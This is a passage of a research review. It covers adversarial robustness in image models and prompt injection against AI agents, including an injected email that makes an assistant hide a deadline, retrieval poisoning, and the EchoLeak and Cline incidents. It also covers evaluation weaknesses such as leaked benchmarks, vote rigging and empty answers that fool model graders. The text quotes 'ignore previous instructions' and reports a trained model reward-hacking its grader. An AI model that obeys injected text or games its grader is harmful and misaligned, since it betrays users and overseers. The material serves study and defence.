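Adversarial training is a min-max problem. For each image in a small batch, the trainer uses projected gradient descent to search for the allowed change that increases the loss most. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. Each adjustment changes the model, so the trainer has to search again for the next batch. The search may miss the worst change, so this training doesn't guarantee that the model will withstand every allowed change.

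Adversarial training changes which patterns a model relies on. Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, but has the wrong sign in 10% of images. Each weak feature averages 0.005 for A and −0.005 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.001, so its sign almost always gives the right class. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.01 can move that mean from 0.005 to −0.005. The same change is far too small to flip the strong feature's sign.

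| Classifier relies on | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The weak features | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| The strong feature | 90% | 90% |

Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the weak features, while adversarial training produces one that gives them up. These features are an extreme case of what Ilyas and colleagues call useful but not robust, and giving them up lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

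### The best results and what they cost

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under attack, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
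|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry as of April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. With the usual ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they added 300 million synthetic ones. The model sorts 32 × 32 pixel images into ten classes, and training it took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

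More computing power alone will not close the gap between models and humans. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

The curve may level off below 100% partly because some altered images no longer match their labels. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that the best model got wrong. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid because too few of the four had given the original label. In some, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of a different class. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. Three colleagues are a small panel, but the result suggests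 that a perfect score is the wrong target at this limit.

Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and comparing them with an old ordinary network hides much of this drop in accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary one, which is right 99.5% of the time. The robust models' accuracy on ordinary inputs was 12.0 percentage points lower on average. Some of that gap exists because robust models often use older designs. When they were compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the gap was 7.6 points.

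The results are worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, Bunzel found that the ten most robust models averaged 77.9% on clean images, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model, even though the perturbation limit there is only 4/255. A company that adopts such a model to resist attacks, which may be rare, makes more errors on ordinary inputs for all its customers.

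Developers can save computing power by searching for the harmful change in one step instead of ten, but a network trained this way can learn to resist the one-step attack while remaining defenceless against attacks with more steps. In one test in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with one-step changes limited to 12/255 classified 80.23% of clean images correctly, but none under AutoAttack.

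### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a certified defence, meaning that it comes with a proof of robustness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. An attacker's change shifts every noisy copy by the same small amount, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

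The guarantee concerns the length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Suppose there are two classes, the noise has standard deviation σ, and a share p of noisy copies gets the majority answer. No change shorter than this radius can overturn the majority:

radius = σ × z(p)

Here z(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with noise of 0.5 the radius is

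0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

The case of a flat boundary between the classes shows where the formula comes from. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the input must lie 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. Moving the input that far towards the boundary would put it on the boundary, and the votes would split evenly. The proof shows that no other shape of boundary would let a shorter change overturn the majority.

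If an attacker changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the length of the change is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

The guaranteed radius is little more than a third of 1.74. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount, the guarantee holds only up to about 2.9/255. To cover 1.74 with the same noise, about 99.975% of noisy copies would have to agree. The developer can only estimate that share from a sample, and would need about 27,000 copies to establish it with 99.9% confidence, even if all of them agreed. Stronger noise would increase the radius, but the current noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is already half the range from black to white and hides much of the picture.

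Within its radius, the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Other methods can certify the 8/255 limit, but with much lower accuracy. One such network on RobustBench classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and is provably correct on 32.24% of images under any allowed attack. Certificates can also be wrong if the software that produces them has bugs. Talluri cites work by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verification programs.

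### Defences that failed

Most proposed defences are supported by reports that known attacks failed against them, rather than by proofs of robustness. Researchers have repeatedly broken such defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

One popular defence was to detect altered inputs and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. One detector, by Grosse and colleagues, added a class for adversarial inputs to the network. It caught 98.5% of the handwritten digits that had been altered to fool an unprotected network. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the protected network directly, searching for changes that also avoided the added class. Every attempt succeeded, and the changes were on average only about 10% larger than those used against the unprotected network.

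Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attackers who did not know about them. Against attackers who did, five gave no additional protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Keeping a detector secret doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who knows its general design can train a similar one, find inputs that evade it, and count on the same inputs evading the original.

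The next year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and got past seven. Their paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), describes a common fault in which the defences made useful gradients hard to compute, so standard attacks failed even though harmful changes to the input still existed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes: steps with no correct gradient, randomness, and very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

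A simple defence rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack makes no change. But the attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding and then apply the full change of 8/255, or about 0.031. About 31% of values then round to the next tenth, and each of those moves by 0.1. The average change after rounding is still about 0.031, so the defence has hardly weakened the attack.

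Many early tests of defences against adversarial inputs used attacks that were not designed around the defence being tested. Researchers then began testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried such tests. Researchers usually test their own defences, and they have little incentive to keep improving an attack that fails.

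### What an adaptive test must do

An adaptive test has to attack the whole system, including any detector and any step that cleans the input. The attacker also needs a suitable loss function for the search. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a defence look much stronger than it was. For a system with a separate detector, they combined the scores of the classifier and the detector into one function and kept the two on a similar scale, because the search might otherwise concentrate on fooling only one of them.

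If a defence uses randomness, a single run gives a misleading gradient, so the tester has to average over many runs. Diffusion purification, for example, adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove the noise, in the hope of removing the attacker's change too. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found its apparent robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random runs. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this.

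Testers also need ways to notice when an attack has failed for the wrong reason. An attack should not get weaker when it takes more steps, and an attacker who knows everything about a model should do at least as well as one who knows nothing. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report a result that fails the second check. They built a network from units that influence one another like coupled oscillators, and trained it without adversarial examples. It classified 86.81% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, a score that would beat the best entry on RobustBench.

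A transfer attack built on an ordinary network then cut the model's accuracy to 70.59%, although it used no knowledge of the model. The stronger attack must therefore have missed some harmful changes. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that better adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. An ordinary network scored 0.31% in the main test, so the design may still be useful, especially since it does not require adversarial training.

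AutoAttack itself is not adaptive, because it runs the same four attacks on every model. RobustBench therefore also records the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. The difference matters most for additions to models that were already robust:

| Addition | Data | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack | Original model, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
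| MeanSparse, on another model | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

With any of the additions, the model seems more robust than the original under AutoAttack but is slightly less robust under the best known attack. The additions seem to have hindered AutoAttack without making the models harder to fool.

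For adversarially trained models without such additions, AutoAttack seems to be close to the best that current attacks can do. Scionis and colleagues assembled new sets of attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models that they had not used to choose the attacks. When the change to each input value was limited, their largest set did at least as well as AutoAttack on ten of the models, but most of the differences were well under one percentage point on their scale.

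Language models could eventually take over some of this work. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by another team led by Carlini, in which the best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

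### Is detection easier than classification?

Some defences flag adversarial inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. Tramèr proved that detecting these inputs is not much easier than classifying them, if the amount of computation is ignored. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes up to a certain size could use it to build a classifier that withstands changes half as large.

The proof uses a search, shown here with a single number in place of an image. Suppose the clean input is 10 and the attacker may move it by up to 2. A system with a robust detector accepts 10 and labels it correctly. It either correctly labels or rejects every other value from 8 to 12. Now suppose a classifier that cannot reject inputs receives 11 and knows the attacker moved the input by at most 1. It runs the first system on every value from 10 to 12 and returns the label of any value the system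 accepts. The system accepts at least one value, because the clean input is in that range. It labels every accepted value correctly, because the whole range lies between 8 and 12.

The search is impossible in practice for images. If an attacker can change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, each value has nine possibilities, so there are about 10^2,931 images to check. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast detector where no fast robust classifier exists.

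If a detector really withstood perturbations of 8/255 on nearly all CIFAR-10 images, then a classifier with unlimited computing power could withstand perturbations of 4/255 on nearly all of them. Researchers have not come close to this with practical classifiers, so a simple detector reported to withstand 8/255 was more likely tested with a weak attack.

### Attacks of a different type

Adversarial training prepares a model for the kinds of changes used in training. Turning one pixel of a 32×32 colour image from black to white is a change with a Euclidean length of √3, or about 1.73, almost the same as the 1.74 for changing every value by 8/255. But if training limits the change in each value to 8/255, it never includes such an image, because each of the pixel's three values changes by almost 32 times that limit. Attackers can also rotate an image, shift it or alter its colours. These changes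 can be large, whether measured by Euclidean length or by the largest change in any value, while the picture remains easy to recognise.

Averages over several attack types can hide a serious weakness. If a model keeps 70% accuracy under one attack, 60% under a second and 5% under a third, its average is 45%, but an attacker who knows these figures will use the third. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average robustness had improved. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case accuracy was 23.5 percentage points below the average.

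Developers can train a model on several attack types at once, or add new types as they appear. Dai and colleagues tried the second approach in 2025 with more than 100 combinations of attacks, and the models kept much of their resistance to earlier types. But such training does not guarantee resistance to attack types it did not include.

### What has improved

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to almost 74% since 2018, but progress has slowed, and the best entry in April 2026 was almost two years old. Some recent work reports gains on smaller networks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition that raised one small network's score against a combination of attacks by 4.99%, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Given the record of earlier additions, outside researchers need to test this one with attacks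 designed against it.

Testing has improved more clearly than the defences have. In 2020, AutoAttack's designers re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than published in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points, according to Talluri. A standard test and a public record of stronger attacks now make such overestimates easier to catch.

Commercial vision-language models remain vulnerable to adversarial images despite these advances, and Zhang and colleagues call the robustness of visual representations a largely unsolved problem. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help here, because the model misidentifies what the image shows and gives an otherwise acceptable answer based on that mistake.

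## Instructions hidden in the data a language model reads

Altered pixels can make a model misidentify a picture, but altered text can also contain instructions that a language model follows. This has been called prompt injection since 2022. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the system plants text in an email, web page or file that the system will later read.

### From an email to an action

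Suppose an assistant has access to a user's mailbox. Its developer has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before everything else. The user asks whether anything urgent has arrived. The assistant's software joins these two texts, converts them to tokens and passes them to the model. The model writes a request for the new emails, and the software fetches them and adds them to the end of the same sequence. The model then computes

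probability of the next token, given (system prompt + user's request + emails + its own output so far)

The emails enter this calculation in the same way as the system prompt. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and the software can stop outsiders from inserting them. But the model has only learned from examples what these tokens usually mean, so they influence its predictions without enforcing anything.

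*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which an assistant summarizes a user's new emails. One email that looks like marketing contains a request to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it writes a command to mark the deadline email as read. The software carries out the command because the assistant is allowed to mark emails as read. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

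### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. A careless programmer builds the query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '[visitor's text]'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` ends the name early with the quotation mark, and the rest becomes part of the command. The condition is now true for every row, so the database returns every customer's orders. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the structure of the command before filling in the visitor's text. It then looks for a customer called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds no match.

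In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. A database treats commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary one, but he argues that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful.

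Some researchers reply that the boundary can be in the software around the model rather than inside it. David C himself recommends work on designs that do this by Debenedetti and colleagues and by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. In one such design, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a fixed list of steps, such as fetching the new emails, summarising them and showing the summary. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails. The software treats the summary as a value, much as a database treats the visitor's name. The marketing email cannot get the deadline email marked as read, because no step in the plan marks emails as read.

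The marketing email could still cause the second model to leave the deadline out of the summary. Parameterised queries have a similar limit, since they stop a visitor from running commands but not from entering a false name. The analogy with SQL therefore works better for an agent's actions than David C's title suggests. The main drawback of such designs is that they are less flexible. A user who says "do what my accountant's email asks" wants the email to determine the actions, so a plan written before the email is read cannot include the right steps. How much security these designs can offer depends on how often users want agents to work this way.

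### A message, a document store or the training data

An instruction injected into an email affects only the work for which the model reads that email, but poisoned training data, as in Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, can affect answers even when nothing in the input comes from the attacker.

Many companies use retrieval so that a language model can answer from a searchable collection of their documents, such as an internal wiki. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can poison it, influencing every answer for which the search selects that document.

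A large collection offers little protection against a planted document, because the search passes only the best matches to the model. Suppose the search picks the three documents most similar to the question out of 100,000. For a question about a supplier's bank details, the best genuine documents score 0.78, 0.74 and 0.71. A planted document that scores 0.80 reaches the model, although it makes up only 0.001% of the collection. The attacker has to guess what people will ask, but doesn't need to hide an instruction in the document. A false account number is enough, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

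| | Single input | Document store | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to put text where the system will read it | A way to add or edit a document that searches will return | Examples that get through collection and filtering |
| What it affects | Work that uses this input | Every answer for which the search returns the document | Any answer, or only those with a trigger |
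| How long it lasts | Usually one session | Until someone removes the document and its copies | As long as anyone uses the model or its descendants |
| Who can undo it | The user, by starting a new session | Whoever manages the store | Whoever can retrain or repair the model |

Removing the injected text does not reverse actions an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment. An attack can also move from one column to the next. If an injected instruction makes an agent save a note to its long-term memory, the agent may read that note in every later session. If the developer then trains on records of those sessions, the attacker's text could become training data.

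### Two incidents

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's emails and files to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could send an employee an email that made Copilot leak data from the employee's session, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter and sent the data out through a Microsoft web address that Copilot was allowed to contact. A list of approved servers therefore protects data only if none of those servers will pass it on.

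Microsoft fixed the flaw before the details became public in June 2025 and said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and its type as command injection.

In February 2026, a case involving the coding agent Cline affected users. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job in which Claude sorted problem reports on GitHub, where anyone can file one. Claude could run commands on the job's temporary computer, so instructions in a report's title could have made it run an attacker's code. The job had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a file cache with another job that held the credentials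 for publishing new versions. An attacker could have used the cache to reach those credentials.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January, but the company did not act until he published his findings on 9 February. It removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed credential active. On 17 February somebody used that credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads, which is not necessarily 4,000 machines.

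Rizwan says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that no user data was stolen. He explains how a prompt injection could have exposed the credential but not how this attacker got it. The blog that LWN quotes states as fact that the attacker got it through a prompt injection in a report title. The incident is good evidence that the weakness existed and that somebody misused a credential it had exposed, but the published account does not show that the attacker used the weakness to get the credential.

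### How often attacks on agents succeed

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with the support of government institutes and AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply gave no sign of the action in roughly half of those.

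A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against persistent attackers. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. But the attackers could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers usually have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

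Attacks that succeeded against one model often worked on others. Those that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none that succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Near-copies of one template succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a science test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31, not statistically significant), and a model's family and training seemed to matter more than its capability.

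*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models on 40 tasks without added defences, found a higher average. One language model acting as judge classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while simpler automatic checks put the figure at 15.4%. The two studies used different attacks and models, so their averages are not directly comparable. *INFUSE* also found that, by the judge's count, the rate at which GPT-4o-mini completed the user's task fell from 77.5% to 62.6% when its data contained an injection, so an attack can do damage even if the agent does not obey it.

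Results for a single model depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026:

| Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | not needed |
| Computer operated through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | not reported by VentureBeat |
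| Computer operated through its screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Newer models resist these attacks better. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own software, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and real attackers will also try things that the testers did not.

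Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies were assessing their own products.

### Defences that try to stop the model from obeying

Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions by source, usually with the system prompt first, the user next and retrieved text last. They include conflicts in the training examples, such as a web page containing an instruction to abandon the user's task, and reward the model for continuing the task. This training makes the model more likely to follow the ranking but doesn't guarantee it, and like adversarial training on images, it may not prepare the model for attacks unlike those in the examples. The model also can't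 ignore every instruction in retrieved text, because a user may ask an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page.

Another method is to mark untrusted text, for example by putting it between tags and telling the model to treat everything inside them as data. David C thinks this makes attacks harder. A third method is to filter inputs for injected instructions before the model reads them. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways.

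Many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, like many for image classifiers, looked strong until somebody designed attacks specifically for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with such adaptive attacks. In the original evaluations, attackers' success rates were near zero against most of them, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Two of the defences altered the prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

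Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort it takes to break each defence. A defence that fails their test may still stop a casual attacker, and safeguards can improve. In Anthropic's test of a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker's success rate was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the company's older ones and 1.4% with its newer ones. Still, a company that gives an agent access to its bank account should assume that some injections will get through.

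### Limiting what the agent can do

If an injection succeeds, the harm depends on what the agent can do. Like Brauchler, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can call. He wants them to limit those tools with ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant that reads a stranger's email would have to stay restricted for as long as the email, or anything the model wrote after reading it, remains in the input.

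Permission checks also help, but they do not stop every attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against what the user is authorised to do. This would stop an agent from opening a colleague's files, but it would not help in the deadline example, because users are authorised to mark their own emails as read.

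TechRepublic also recommends human approval for payments, data exports, the use of credentials and destructive operations. Approval works best when the software shows the exact action rather than the model's description, which may be misleading if the model is compromised. People who have to approve hundreds of routine actions may stop reading them, so designers have to reserve approval for the few that matter.

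Designers also need to check what an agent can reach indirectly. The Cline job had narrow GitHub permissions, but the shared cache connected it to the publishing credentials. The company has since removed the job and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. It has also replaced its long-lived npm credentials with a system that ties each release to a recorded build, and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

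Logs can reveal an attack in progress, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed tool calls leave a record. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems whose owners could not tolerate even an occasional successful attack.

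## Evaluation data as an attack surface

A model's score on evaluation data helps developers decide whether to release it and customers decide whether to buy it. The score estimates the model's average performance on inputs like those in the test set. If a model gets 9,500 of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs right, its true accuracy on such inputs is very probably between 94.6% and 95.4%.

This holds only if the model has not already seen the test inputs and they are a fair sample of what it will process in use. The answer key must also be right, and the scorer must give credit only for correct work. Accidents or attackers can break any of these conditions.

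### A trigger the test never contains

A random test can easily miss a backdoor or any other rare failure. If a trigger turns up by chance in one ordinary input in ten million, a test set of 10,000 random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. A tester would need about 30 million random inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If it did appear once in a set of 10,000, the wrong answer would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the margin of error. So it is unsurprising that Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones.

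Testers can add inputs chosen to provoke failures, as in adaptive tests of defences, but they need some idea of what to look for, because even a string of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities.

### Questions the model has already seen

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and writes a change, which is graded by running tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on it.

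One reason was leakage, the presence of test questions or their answers in training data. The problems and their repairs are public, and many model developers train on the projects that the problems come from. To test for memorization, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the reference repair and could change its approach over 15 turns. Each of the three models reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini output both for one problem after receiving only the problem's ID.

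This is good evidence that the models had trained on some of the problems, but the audit does not estimate how many points that training added to any score. Leakage can happen by accident when a crawler collects a public test along with other data. A developer can also train on the test deliberately to raise a score, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

### Questions with the wrong answer key

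The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions missing from the description. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the description does not include this name, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

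The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, so it does not estimate the flaw rate for the whole set. But the flawed problems found, about 82, make up at least 16% of the 500, even though three experts had checked each problem before the set's release.

Faulty tests lower scores and leakage raises them, but the two effects don't simply cancel out, because some faulty tests favor memorization over skill. A model that has memorized the original repair uses the name `get_annotation` and passes, while a model that works out its own repair may fail. OpenAI first noticed the leakage because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve as written.

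A private test can still have wrong answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, run by the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that this version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but few people can check an answer that takes a specialist hours or days to find.

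### Rigged votes

Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, has no answer key. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which on the usual scale satisfy

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A model rated 10 points above another should win 51.4% of their contests. When adjacent models on the leaderboard are this close, a small number of dishonest votes can change their order.

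An attacker who wants to promote a model on a leaderboard first has to recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), the attacker sends chosen prompts to many models in advance and trains a simple classifier on the words in their answers. Building the classifier cost about $440, and with the best prompts it recognised most target models more than 95% of the time. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes, moving the fifth-ranked model up to fourth took 322 dishonest votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. Because the site picks models at random, casting those 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts.

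Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, made the attack more efficient by also voting in contests that did not include the promoted model. If that model is just behind a rival, a vote for any third model against the rival can move the promoted model ahead by lowering the rival's rating. With 20,000 contests and full knowledge of which model wrote each answer, this raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only in the promoted model's own contests. When a classifier had to identify 25 models from their answers, the average gain was three to five places.

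Both teams worked offline to avoid corrupting the real leaderboard. In early 2025 its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate it, so this work shows only that the attack was feasible. Leaderboards for image generators have a similar weakness. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports about 85% accuracy in telling 22 models apart, at about $5.40 per image identified.

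A provider can also gain an advantage without any false votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and the random error in each rating had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest rating would on average be about 10 points too high. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome, but picking the highest of several noisy ratings tends to inflate the score regardless.

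### Empty answers that pass

Developers often have a language model grade answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered a weakness in such graders when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution", because the grader accepted them as correct.

The researchers then gave various graders ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". Each grader also saw the question and the correct answer. The table shows how often some of the graders accepted these responses on one of the five question sets.

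| Grader | Average over the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Retrained grader (7 billion parameters) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the graders that developers use now. Asking a grader to reason step by step, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help, but retraining did. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 generated solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting grader rejected nearly all the empty responses in every question set and still agreed closely with human judges. But the ten responses were a fixed list, and an attacker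 could look for others that work against the new grader.

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a related attack on graders that screen text for harmful content, in which cheerful emojis push the grader towards judging a text harmless.

### When the system under test attacks the test

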